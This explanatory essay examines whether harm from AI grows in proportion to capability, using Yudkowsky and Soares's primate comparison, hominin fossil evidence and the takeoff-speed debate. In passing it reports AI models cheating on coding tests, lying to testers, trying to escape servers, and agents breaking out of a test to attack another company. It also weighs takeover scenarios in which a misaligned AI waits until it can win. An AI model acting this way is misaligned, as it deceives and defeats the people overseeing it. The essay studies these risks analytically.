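# Does harm from AI grow in proportion to its capability? The primate comparison and what early failures can show

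## What is the argument?

As AI systems become more capable, the damage they could do also grows, but not necessarily at the same rate. The rate matters when deciding how carefully to proceed. If a system halfway to being able to ruin the world did about half that much damage, people would live through serious accidents well before the fatal one and could stop. But if systems did almost no damage until one was capable enough to ruin the world, years without accidents would be a poor reason for confidence.

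Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the possibility of such a late surprise seriously. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. An online supplement answers readers' questions. On one of its pages, *Will there be warning shots?*, they write that it is not as though "an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence" would destroy a tenth of the planet, any more than "primates that are a tenth of the way to being hominids" would travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. (Biologists count all the great apes as hominids. Yudkowsky and Soares mean roughly the hominins, the human line after its split from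 chimpanzees.)

A warning shot is an AI failure or limited disaster that could alert people to a larger danger while they still have time to act. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) explains that people who work on AI policy talk about warning shots so much because AI does far less harm now than some expect it to do later, and many people are waiting for more evidence before they support drastic measures. A frightening but survivable accident might provide that evidence. One candidate is the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Experts cited in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (CBS News, 2026) called the attack a wake-up call.

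By August 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their page, AI models had already cheated on coding problems, lied to the people testing them and, in laboratory settings, tried to escape their servers. They recall that fifteen years earlier, some people thought such behaviour would surely make the world take notice, but the response was mostly indifference. They suggest this is partly because everything happened "in the least worrying way possible": rarely, in contrived scenarios, and perhaps only as role-play. They use the primate comparison to explain why one should expect early signs to look like that.

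Capability is what an AI system can do when it tries, as distinct from what it tends to do. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Yudkowsky and Soares call a misaligned AI passively safe if it is too weak to do serious damage, as a tiger cub is for its first few weeks. Superintelligence means an AI that surpasses humanity at nearly every mental task. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares set the threshold at the point where neither individuals nor real-world groups of people could compete with the AI in any practically important domain. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, explicitly includes military ability. With superintelligence defined this way, nobody in this debate disputes that a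 misaligned one would be dangerous, but they disagree about what people would see as AI approaches that level.

### The steps

Yudkowsky and Soares give the comparison one sentence. With the missing premises filled in, it comes to something like this:

1. Some feats require a whole set of abilities at once.
2. An agent with part of the set achieves none of the feat. It does not achieve part of it.
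3. Destroying humanity, or displacing it from control, may be such a feat.
4. AIs that lack some of the necessary abilities may therefore do little that alarms anyone, even if they are misaligned.
5. So the absence of disasters is weak evidence of safety, and the failures that do occur may look trivial.

The idea that a feat can need a complete set of abilities comes from *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why humans could reach the moon when chimpanzees, whose brains are similar but smaller, cannot. They suggest that many factors may each have had to be "good enough" before the whole could work. An AI might likewise lag in, say, long-term memory and then make a large practical jump once that last deficit is gone. They offer this as one guess among several, since the key might instead have been communication, abstract thought, or something nobody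 has considered. The premise is plausible, but they do not claim to have established it even for humans.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book critically for the magazine *Asterisk*, gives some reason to think that overthrowing humanity is that sort of feat, although she draws a different conclusion. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she argues that taking over the world means overcoming many problems that intelligence alone may not solve. Designing a biological weapon, for example, might take long rounds of real experiments because the data for a good simulation do not exist. If she is right, an AI would need a great deal in place before it could win. She also infers that there is a very wide range of capability in which AIs exceed human experts but still cannot defeat humanity single-handed. A range that wide leaves plenty of room for things to go visibly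 wrong.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from "weaker AIs cannot destroy humanity" to "weaker AIs may do little that alarms anyone". An AI with only some of the abilities needed to destroy humanity might still cripple a power grid or help somebody make a pathogen. On the same page as the primate comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine a terrorist who uses AI to create a bioweapon that decimates the population. They worry that people would draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster, which is a claim about politics. The primate comparison supports the narrower claim that extinction has no small-scale version that must come first. It does not show that weaker AIs will do little that alarms anyone.

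The claim that a record without disasters is weak evidence of safety is better supported, and probability theory shows when it is true. Suppose someone thinks an AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned AI never causes a disaster. If the AI is so weak that a misaligned version would have only a 2 percent chance of causing a visible disaster in a year, then a year without one lowers the probability of misalignment from 50 percent to about 49.5 percent. If a misaligned version would have had an 80 percent chance, the same year lowers it to about 17 percent. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the AI could have done damage, so while an AI is passively safe, its clean record is almost no evidence about its aims. The record should count for more as the AI becomes able to do real harm, unless a misaligned AI would hold back until it could win.

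Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to distrust an AI's record of good behavior. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide the history of AI into the time before an AI could defeat humanity if it tried and the time after. An AI that behaves well Before has done so without a realistic chance to take over, and it might behave differently once it has one. They also think the change could come without warning. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they write that once AIs can automate all of AI research, development could "in theory" get out of control inside a laboratory, with no earlier event noticeable enough to alert anyone.

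### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who quote the comparison often use it to support one of three conclusions: that harm is not proportional to capability, that harm grows in jumps, or that we can learn nothing from early failures. These are separate claims, and a person can accept the first while rejecting the other two.

Harm is proportional to capability when both change by the same factor, so a tenth of the capability brings a tenth of the harm. Growth is smooth when it has no jumps, though it can still be very steep. A threshold effect occurs when a small change in some quantity near a critical value causes a large change in outcome. The supplement's example is a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron yields slightly less than one new neutron on average and keeps growing if it yields slightly more.

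A simple curve shows how these differ. In this example, capability and harm both run from 0 to 1, and harm equals the cube of capability. A capability of 1 is the level at which an AI could destroy humanity. The table compares this curve with proportional growth and with a threshold set arbitrarily at 95 percent.

| Capability | Harm if proportional | Harm if it is the cube of capability | Harm with a threshold at 95% |
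|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 72.9% | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the cubic curve, an AI with a tenth of the capability does a thousandth of the harm, a hundred times less than if harm were proportional to capability. Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that it does not destroy a tenth of the planet. But the curve has no jump, and it gives ample warning, since a thousandth of eight billion people is eight million dead, and an AI with half the capability would kill a billion.

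Suppose an AI with a tenth of the capability needed to kill everyone would kill fewer than a hundred people. Harm would then have to rise with about the eighth power of capability, and an AI with half the needed capability would still kill some 31 million. So disproportionate growth alone does not imply that there would be no warning shots. That conclusion requires a threshold, an extraordinarily steep curve, an AI that conceals what it can do, or a very short time between AI reaching half the needed capability and reaching all of it.

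Whether early failures teach anything is a separate question, because the size of an accident doesn't determine how much people can learn from it. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, whose spacecraft had not yet left the ground. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and six of the seven crews that the agency later sent to land on the moon did so. Yudkowsky and Soares use this story to argue that NASA could learn because it understood its machine and was already close to a working one. They think AI companies do not understand their models, and so respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Their argument would fail if researchers came to understand AI models well, but it does not depend on whether harm grows in proportion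 to capability.

The book's defenders accept that work on today's systems is relevant. In a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill quotes their position that such work is "insufficient, not irrelevant". He asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, which seems the right question.

### A tenth of what?

There is no agreed unit for measuring whether an AI is "a tenth of the way to superintelligence." One possible unit is the parameter, a value in a language model that is adjusted during training. Yudkowsky and Soares give 1.5 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-2, 175 billion for GPT-3 and, on an unofficial estimate, 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. GPT-3 was therefore about a tenth of the way from GPT-2 to GPT-4 if we count parameters, but two-thirds of the way if we count multiplications by ten, and both counts are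 valid.

Other measures have the same problem. The research organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has grown roughly exponentially. An AI that can manage tasks a tenth as long as some target is therefore only a little over three doublings away from it, and may reach it soon. For primates, one could use brain size. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so by volume a chimpanzee is between a quarter and a third of the way to being human. Calendar time gives a very different result, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's joke that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to finish the trip.

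The end of the scale is also blurred. Computers didn't begin to play chess at a human level on any exact day, although they had clearly reached that level by the time one could easily beat the world champion. Collier doubts that there is a particular IQ at which an AI could take over the world, since success also depends on how people and other AIs respond.

Whether harm is proportional to capability depends on the units used to measure capability. If harm grows as the cube of capability on one scale, it is exactly proportional to capability on a new scale defined as the cube of the old one, though nothing in the world has changed. Whether limited disasters come before an unlimited one, and how many months or years separate them, stay the same whatever the units. A break in the curve also remains, as long as the new scale has no break of its own. These are the things worth asking about, and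 "a tenth" can serve only as shorthand for "some way along, but far from the end".

The primates are a counterexample to the rule that achievement always rises in proportion to ability, so nobody can argue that AI harm *must* be proportional because outcomes always are. But this does not rule out AI harm being proportional. Ten bricklayers lay roughly ten times as many bricks as one, and that does not settle the question for AI either. Reaching the moon is also a hand-picked example, and it is an achievement rather than a harm. Other things that hominins did, such as killing large animals, may have grown quite differently.

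### What Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim

Asked whether there will be warning shots, they answer "Maybe". *The Lemoine Effect*, a page about how early false alarms can lead people to dismiss later ones, says a shock that alerts the world is possible, but that it is more likely that no such event comes, that it comes too late, or that the world responds in a confused way. They also hedge their conclusion from the primates, saying only that there *might* not be any unambiguously alarming behaviour while AIs are still passively safe.

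Proponents of this argument say at length that AI has already given warnings, and the list has grown. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. That is harder to dismiss as a contrived laboratory scenario, and the remark about the least worrying way possible now looks dated. The attack does not settle which curve is right, though. If harm rises steeply but smoothly with capability, we would expect a serious break-in far short of catastrophe at some point, but such a break-in is also compatible with a threshold further on.

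Finally, their main thesis does not depend on the comparison. They write that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, though thresholds do affect how soon people must act. The claim requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, quickly or slowly. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier reports that Yudkowsky told her much the same about fast takeoff, a rapid passage from below human ability to far above it. She disagrees, arguing that humanity gets more than one try if progress is continuous. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt may provide useful information, but gives nobody experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

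Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different probabilities. Once people face a misaligned AI that can defeat them, it matters little how gradually AI improved. But gradual improvement could make them much less likely to ever face one, since a long run of weaker, visibly misbehaving systems would give them time and motive to change course.

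## How did ability, achievement and harm grow in the human lineage?

The primate comparison depends on a single achievement, reaching the moon, which may be unusual. Our ancestors did not get there a tenth of the way at a time. Fossil skulls and stone tools give a rough history of hominin ability, which we can compare with how far people have travelled from Earth and what happened to the animals that lived alongside them.

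### Brains

Researchers can't test the intelligence of extinct species, so they measure braincase volume instead. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists the average for every species with a usable skull. The table gives some of these figures, with rough dates, next to the chimpanzee average of 405 ml.

| Species | Rough date | Average volume | Relative to a chimpanzee | Skulls |
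|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 365 ml | 0.9 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.5 million | 446 ml | 1.1 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 million | 609 ml | 1.5 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.7 million | 825 ml | 2.0 | 4 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 500,000 | 1,227 ml | 3.0 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 100,000 | 1,415 ml | 3.5 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | before 12,000 | 1,499 ml | 3.7 | 29 |
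| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,330 ml | 3.3 | over 500 |

For roughly the first half of this history, hominin brains were about the size of a chimpanzee's. Most of the growth came in the last two million years, and it did not occur in every species. *Homo naledi*, which lived about 300,000 years ago, had a brain of about 512 ml.

Researchers disagree about how steady the growth was. Larger-brained species might have replaced smaller-brained ones, or brains might have grown within each species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They collected 285 skulls of known capacity and assigned each one a date, a species and a body weight. Because many of these assignments are uncertain, they ran the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with different plausible values and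 a different family tree. Relative to body weight, brains grew over time within species, faster in later species than in early ones and fastest in Neanderthals. New species kept the relative brain size their ancestors had reached. The team concludes that growth was gradual but accelerating, and rejects the older view that it came in short bursts between long standstills. One weakness is that 184 of the 285 skulls had no weight estimate of their own, so the team drew one at random from the range for similar specimens. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also favours acceleration.

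Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found that brain size grew in bursts, a pattern Püschel and colleagues reject. He merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls and averaged brain volume over intervals of 100,000 years. Brain volume changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, then grew until 1.5 million years ago. It levelled off until 700,000 years ago and then grew almost to the present. Tattersall and his co-authors also call the growth highly irregular. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes a gradual trend with large additional jumps, including an 80 percent expansion about 1.9 million years ago.

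Some of this disagreement may arise because Gingerich measured absolute brain size, whereas Püschel and colleagues measured it relative to body weight. A new species with a bigger body could have a much larger brain than earlier species, but one that was hardly larger relative to its body weight.

The dispute doesn't much affect the primate comparison, because on any of these accounts hominin brains grew very slowly compared with the few years people took to get from low orbit to the moon. Even Gingerich's shorter burst lasted half a million years, or 20,000 generations at the 25 years per generation he assumes.

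Brain volume is also a poor guide to what a population can do. Tattersall and colleagues point out that australopiths, the small-brained hominins that preceded *Homo*, started making stone tools without any noticeable growth in their brains at the time or soon after. People today have brains about 11 percent smaller than those of their Ice Age ancestors, yet they have built moon rockets.

### Stone tools

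Stone tools are more direct evidence of what hominins could do. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) looked for when hominins came to depend on cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that each generation learns from the last and improves. They counted the separate operations needed to make a tool, which Paige compares to the steps of a recipe in Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. According to ScienceAlert, the sample was 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites.

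To interpret the counts, Paige and Perreault needed to know how complicated a tool can get without cumulative culture. They built a baseline from the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, from experiments in which people with no training chipped stone, and from flakes struck at random. These took between one and six steps. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results for three periods:

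| Period | Steps per tool | Compared with the baseline of 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | within 1 to 6 | inside it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | at its upper end |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | far above it |

Making a sharpened flake found in Ethiopia, 2.6 million years old, took three steps. By about 300,000 years ago, hominins were making tools twice as complex as the stone hammers that chimpanzees use to crack nuts. More than four-fifths of the whole period had passed before hominin tools were clearly more complex than what an untrained person could make.

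*A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) looked for gaps between dated sites of the Oldowan, the simple chipped-stone tradition that was widespread in Africa by 2.6 million years ago. It found none long enough to suggest that toolmaking ever died out. Hominins apparently handed the technique down for hundreds of thousands of years with very little improvement, and only much later began to build on it quickly.

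This is the closest thing to a threshold in the history of hominin ability, and it falls near the start of Gingerich's last phase of brain growth. The date is uncertain, however, because sixty-two sequences over 3.3 million years average one per 53,000 years, too few to distinguish a sudden change from one that took a thousand generations. The evidence is also limited to stone. Alex Mesoudi, an anthropologist at the University of Exeter who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that wooden structures, ropes or nets could have come earlier and left no trace. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a broader range for the earliest evidence of cumulative culture, between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago.

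*Complexity and technological evolution* makes a more general objection, that well-known studies cited as evidence of technology's growing complexity did not measure complexity. They counted scientific discoveries or showed that new machines descend from old ones. The objection applies less to Paige and Perreault, who counted the steps needed to make a tool. But a tool that takes more steps to make is not always better, and the number of steps doesn't show how many people had the tool.

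### The distance record

The moon is on average 384,400 km away. The table shows the farthest anyone had been from Earth by the end of each year of the 1960s in which people flew in space, and the current record.

| Year | Record flight | Greatest distance so far | Share of the way to the moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Vostok 1 | about 330 km | 0.1% |
| 1962 | no new record | about 330 km | 0.1% |
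| 1963 | no new record | about 330 km | 0.1% |
| 1964 | Voskhod 1 | under 500 km | 0.1% |
| 1965 | Voskhod 2 | about 500 km | 0.1% |
| 1966 | Gemini 11 | 1,370 km | 0.4% |
| 1967 | no new record | 1,370 km | 0.4% |
| 1968 | Apollo 8 | 377,000 km | 98% |
| 1969 | Apollo 10 | just under 400,000 km | 104% |
| 1970 | Apollo 13 | 400,000 km | 104% |
| 2026 | Artemis II | about 407,000 km | 106% |

When Apollo 8 orbited the moon, its crew travelled about 275 times as far from Earth as the Gemini 11 crew had 27 months before. Every other crewed spaceflight has either stayed within about 1,500 km of Earth or gone to the moon. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the record distance from Earth rose in a sudden jump, at least for people.

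The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also right when it jokes that the second half of the journey to the moon takes two days. A spacecraft coasting to the moon slows as it climbs away from Earth, so the second half takes longer than the first. Apollo 8 passed the halfway point about a day after launch and reached lunar orbit about two days later. The first landing, in July 1969, took another day because the Apollo 11 crew circled the moon before going down.

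The jump is easier to understand in terms of speed. A spacecraft 300 km above the ground needs about 7.7 km per second to stay in orbit and about 10.8 km per second to coast as far as the moon. Astronauts in low orbit already had around 70 percent of the speed needed to reach the moon, but were only about 0.1 percent of the way there. With 90 percent of that speed, they would have risen about 5 percent of the way, and with 99 percent, a little under half. Distance rises continuously with speed, but extremely steeply near the speed needed to reach the moon.

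Unmanned rockets did reach some of the distances between Earth and the moon that crews skipped. In October 1958 the American probe Pioneer 1 set off for the moon, fell slightly short of the required speed and climbed about 30 percent of the way before it dropped back to Earth. Crews skipped those distances largely because there was nothing there to visit. Engineers could test a capsule near Earth and then commit to the full trip. The absence of intermediate crewed flights therefore reflects planning as well as physics.

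The 1970 record for human distance from Earth stood until 2026, when Artemis II carried astronauts farther, as Carpineti and Higgs reported for IFLScience. Rockets, computers and materials improved a great deal during that time, but nobody flew to the moon between Apollo 17 in December 1972 and Artemis II. Achievement, including harmful achievement, can lag behind ability for a long time when nobody chooses to use the ability.

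### Harm to other animals

Hominins killed or displaced other animals long before they built rockets. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) makes the best case that this began very early. It uses 279 fossil finds of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. Only nine of those species still live in the region. The
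study divides the species at a body weight of about 21 kg, because carnivores above that weight mostly hunt animals around their own size, while smaller ones live on much smaller prey.

The fossil record is patchy, so a species usually survived for some time after its last known fossil. The team used a statistical model that estimates both how likely a species was to leave fossils and how likely it was to die out at each time. They then compared how well the histories of temperature, rainfall, water shortage, forest cover and hominin brain size predicted the extinction rate.

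Small carnivores died out at a constant rate throughout, while large ones died out faster and faster. Of the five histories, growing hominin brains and shrinking forests predicted this acceleration well, but the climate measures did not. In the best-fitting version of the brain-size model, the extinction rate rose by the same amount with each extra millilitre of brain. The harm was not quite proportional to brain size, since some carnivores would die out even with no hominins around, but this record comes closer to proportional harm than any other hominin record.

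Faurby and colleagues also tested whether brain size began to matter only after hominins invented stone tools or became good long-distance runners. A model with this late start fitted worse than one in which the relationship held for the full four million years, though they describe the support for this as only moderate.

Brains grew as forests shrank. Over this period each accounts for 87 percent of the variation in the other, so the fossils alone cannot show which one mattered. To try to separate the two, Faurby and colleagues divided present-day Africa into squares of about 9,000 square km and checked how the share of large species among all carnivores varied with rainfall, temperature, forest cover and human activity. They then applied the relationships with climate and forest to the past. These predicted that the share of large carnivores would stay almost constant, but in the fossils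 it fell steadily. They also looked at North America, which had no hominins for nearly all of this time. Forests retreated there too, but large carnivores rose from 34–37 percent of carnivore species to 42–43 percent.

The team concludes that only hominins could plausibly have caused the decline, which goes further than this evidence allows. The map is a reasonable test of whether climate was enough to cause it, but a much weaker test of what an australopith could do, because human activity today means farms, roads and towns. Anything else that changed steadily in East Africa, such as the supply of prey, could also produce the correlation. And in the oldest part of the record, the hominins proposed as the cause had brains about a tenth larger than a chimpanzee's.

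Werdelin and Lewis (2013), in *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness in the Eastern African Plio-Pleistocene*, had already studied the variety of these carnivores rather than the number of species. They scored each species on 16 features of its teeth, plotted species with similar teeth close together, and measured the area of the smallest outline that enclosed them all. Large East African carnivores once included bear-like omnivores and giant otters as well as cats and hyenas, so this area was large.

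| Period | Large species | Area, as a share of the earliest |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 3 million years ago | 19 | 100% |
| 3 to 2.5 million | 17 | 67% |
| 2.5 to 2 million | 15 | 76% |
| 2 to 1.5 million | 15 | 39% |
| Today | 6 | 1.5% |

The famous figure from this work, a loss of nearly 99 percent, comes from the last row. It makes the decline sound more complete than it was, since six of 19 species remained, a loss of about two-thirds. The figure is so high because the outline shrinks a lot when the most unusual species disappear. Fossils from the past 1.5 million years are too sparse for this method, so these data can't show whether the losses between the last two rows came steadily or within a short period.

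The order of the losses fits competition with hominins fairly well. Large omnivores disappeared first, and specialised meat-eaters such as the sabre-toothed cats later, as one might expect if hominins started out as omnivores and came to eat more meat. The sharpest drop within the sampled periods also comes around two million years ago, when, according to Gingerich, hominin brains started to grow. But Werdelin and Lewis consider a drying climate an equally good explanation for the earlier losses, because it would have removed the lakes and forests that large omnivores used. They think the case for competition with hominins is stronger for the later losses.

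The main dissent concerns the largest plant-eaters. *Plio-Pleistocene decline of African megaherbivores* (Faith, Rowan and colleagues, 2018) examined East African plant-eaters weighing over a tonne, such as elephants and their relatives, across seven million years. It found a steady decline that began about 4.6 million years ago, well before any hominin is likely to have hunted such animals, and attributed it to the spread of grassland. If carnivores depended on these animals for food, hominins would not be needed to explain the carnivores' decline. Faurby and colleagues reply that even sabre-toothed cats lived mainly on medium-sized prey, citing chemical traces in bone and the build of the skeleton.

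Both teams could be right, because they studied different animals. But the work on plant-eaters shows that a long decline in large East African mammals could coincide with hominin evolution without hominins causing it. This makes it harder to treat the match between brain size and carnivore extinctions as strong evidence by itself that hominins caused those extinctions.

How early hominins would have done the damage is also uncertain. Faurby and colleagues suggest that they first stole carcasses, perhaps by driving predators off with thorny branches, and only later hunted on a large scale. Domínguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues (2021), in *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic, and this impacted the evolution*, tested the idea of theft using bones from three sites in Olduvai Gorge, Tanzania, that date from 1.84 million years ago. The researchers butchered whole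 carcasses and the remains of lion kills with stone tools, recorded where the cuts fell, and trained several algorithms to tell the two apart. Most of the algorithms classed the Olduvai bones with the whole carcasses. The hominins there evidently got to the meat first, probably by hunting.

That strengthens the case that hominins were serious competitors by 1.84 million years ago. It does not support theft as an explanation for losses two million years earlier, a period with little direct evidence of what hominins did to carnivores. The argument for harm that far back depends on the correlation and on ruling out other explanations.

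The evidence is much stronger for *Homo sapiens*. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly two-thirds of the world's genera (groups of closely related species) of large land mammals died out. Losses were heaviest in Australia and the Americas, which people reached late, and lightest in Africa, where large animals had lived alongside hominins all along. Researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to the climate, which changed greatly as the last ice age ended. But climate is a poor explanation for the extinctions in New Zealand, where people settled around 1300. The moa, giant flightless birds that had survived every previous change in climate there, died out within about two centuries of their arrival.

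These later losses were not proportional to brain size. Brains had stopped growing by then, while people spread to new continents, became more numerous and improved their weapons. So the linear relationship that Faurby and colleagues found, even if it holds for East Africa, cannot describe the whole history. Harm to other animals probably began well before *Homo sapiens*, possibly four million years ago, and became far worse much later.

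### Extinction or spaceflight?

Achievement and harm therefore grew differently in the human lineage. People reached the moon with almost no intermediate steps, while their damage to other species built up over a very long time. Whether evolution is any guide to AI is a separate question, but anyone who uses it as one has to choose between these two histories.

Extinction is a better comparison than the moon landing for most kinds of harm from AI. It is itself a harm, and hominins did not have to intend it. Unlike a moon landing, the damage could also grow gradually. Hominins took food and territory that other animals needed, and a hominin that was slightly better at this did slightly more damage. An AI that pursued its aims at people's expense could likewise hurt some of them long before it could defeat all of them.

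Spaceflight more closely resembles a deliberate AI takeover. The Apollo engineers had a definite goal, gained little by stopping partway, and could wait until everything was ready. An AI that planned to seize control might be in the same position, and might then make few smaller attempts first. But the engineers tested their rockets in public for years, and failures such as Pioneer 1's fall back to Earth were public too, so anyone who followed the programme knew what it was trying to do.

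The fossil record also makes extinctions look more gradual than they would have been for any one species. The carnivore curve combines the fates of 79 lost species, some of which may have vanished quickly, as the moa did. Unlike sabre-toothed cats, which could not learn from the disappearance of giant otters, people can notice when a new technology harms others first. But humans are a single species, and the combined curve cannot show how suddenly one species would die out.

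## Does the evolutionary comparison carry over to AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares use chimpanzees to show that a modest change in a mind can make a vast difference to what it achieves. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's, with no extra "engineering" module that would explain the moon landings. The wiring differs somewhat, and people have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main difference is size. AI developers can achieve even a fourfold increase in size quickly. By Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, OpenAI's models grew that much about every ten months between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

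Scott Alexander adds monkeys to the comparison in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten). Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, and the second produced a species that took over the planet. A company that keeps enlarging its models might likewise see several ordinary improvements and then an enormous one. Alexander also converts evolutionary time into AI time. The seven million years since humans split from chimpanzees are about 1.4 percent of the 500 million since the Cambrian, and 1.4 percent of the history of AI is about a year. He rightly calls this conversion forced, since nothing ties the pace of AI research to the pace of evolution.

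However, there is only one case to go on. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that cleverer animals do not usually dominate less clever ones. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards, which sometimes kill them. So a little more intelligence doesn't always bring a lot more power. Humans seem to have crossed a divide that no other animal has, and the essay leaves open whether another divide separates people from future AIs.

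### Christiano's reply

The best-known reply is *Takeoff speeds* by Paul Christiano (2018), who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time. He argues that AI will transform the world over years, because a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build the worse version first, and it will already have enormous effects. He expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. But according to Alexander, he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

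Chimpanzees are hard to explain on this view, because if they are a slightly worse version of humans, they should have a good part of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano argues that natural selection was not favouring the abilities that later made humans so powerful. Being better at technology, science or passing on knowledge gains chimpanzees little in the way they live. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made them much better at all three but did not evolve for millions of years.

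He gives two reasons why selection would fail to favour something so valuable. Selection does not favour skills because they will matter many generations later. It also acts mostly on individuals, whereas the benefits of shared knowledge go mostly to groups, so someone who teaches the next generation may gain almost nothing personally. As animals and their surroundings change, an ability that was not favoured before can become advantageous, and selection can begin to favour it quite abruptly.

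Christiano argues that the traits evolution selects for change gradually, but other traits can change very fast. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage. If a simple change would make their models much more useful, they have a strong incentive to make it now. So weaker AIs should already do much of what stronger ones do, and progress in usefulness should be fairly smooth.

Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that has designed brilliant products for years but forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. Such a jump could only happen at a company that had been strangely uninterested in profit, whereas AI companies do care about profit.

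### Yudkowsky's answers

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated Christiano's essay, and the transcript contains an early form of the primate comparison. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of their impact, and asks why we don't see chimpanzees whose spaceships get a tenth of the way to the moon.

Yudkowsky thinks that chimpanzees achieve so little because their abilities are not general. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which none of our ancestors practised. Natural selection favoured people who could chip handaxes, carry water and outwit one another, and the resulting brains turned out to be able to build power stations too. He concedes that because AI developers are trying to make their systems general, we should expect generality to grow along a somewhat different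 curve in AI.

His better argument is that some small change to a chimpanzee-like mind can open up many new fields at once. Evolution works by adding genes, and if the relatively few that separate humans from chimpanzees had this effect, then such a change is possible. Developers might find a similar one, whatever evolution was selecting for at the time. Christiano's reply explains why evolution took so long to find the change, and it shows that developers would have a strong motive to find a similar one early, but it doesn't show that AI has no such change still to come.

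Yudkowsky also objects that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and then explains away every exception. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, which contained few new ideas but played far better than earlier programs. He also cites Bitcoin, which had no predecessor with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano answers that AlphaGo improved so much on earlier programs because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by individual programmers. He argues that such jumps get harder once a whole industry has spent heavily on the same problem.

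Yudkowsky doubts that the spending will be in the right place. The Wright brothers' aeroplane received a tiny part of the money going into transport, and the decisive AI could be a similarly odd prototype. Christiano replies that odd prototypes should then also jump from useless to very valuable in other fields before the decisive AI arrives, and that Yudkowsky ought to be able to say where. Yudkowsky answers that regulation would keep many of them off the market. This may be true of medicines and self-driving cars, but it is much less true of software, where Yudkowsky thought a jump in income was more likely.

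Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee comparison should not carry much weight. He notes that Yudkowsky prefers reasoning directly about self-improving AIs to arguing from analogies, but keeps returning to this one.

### Could developers make the same oversight?

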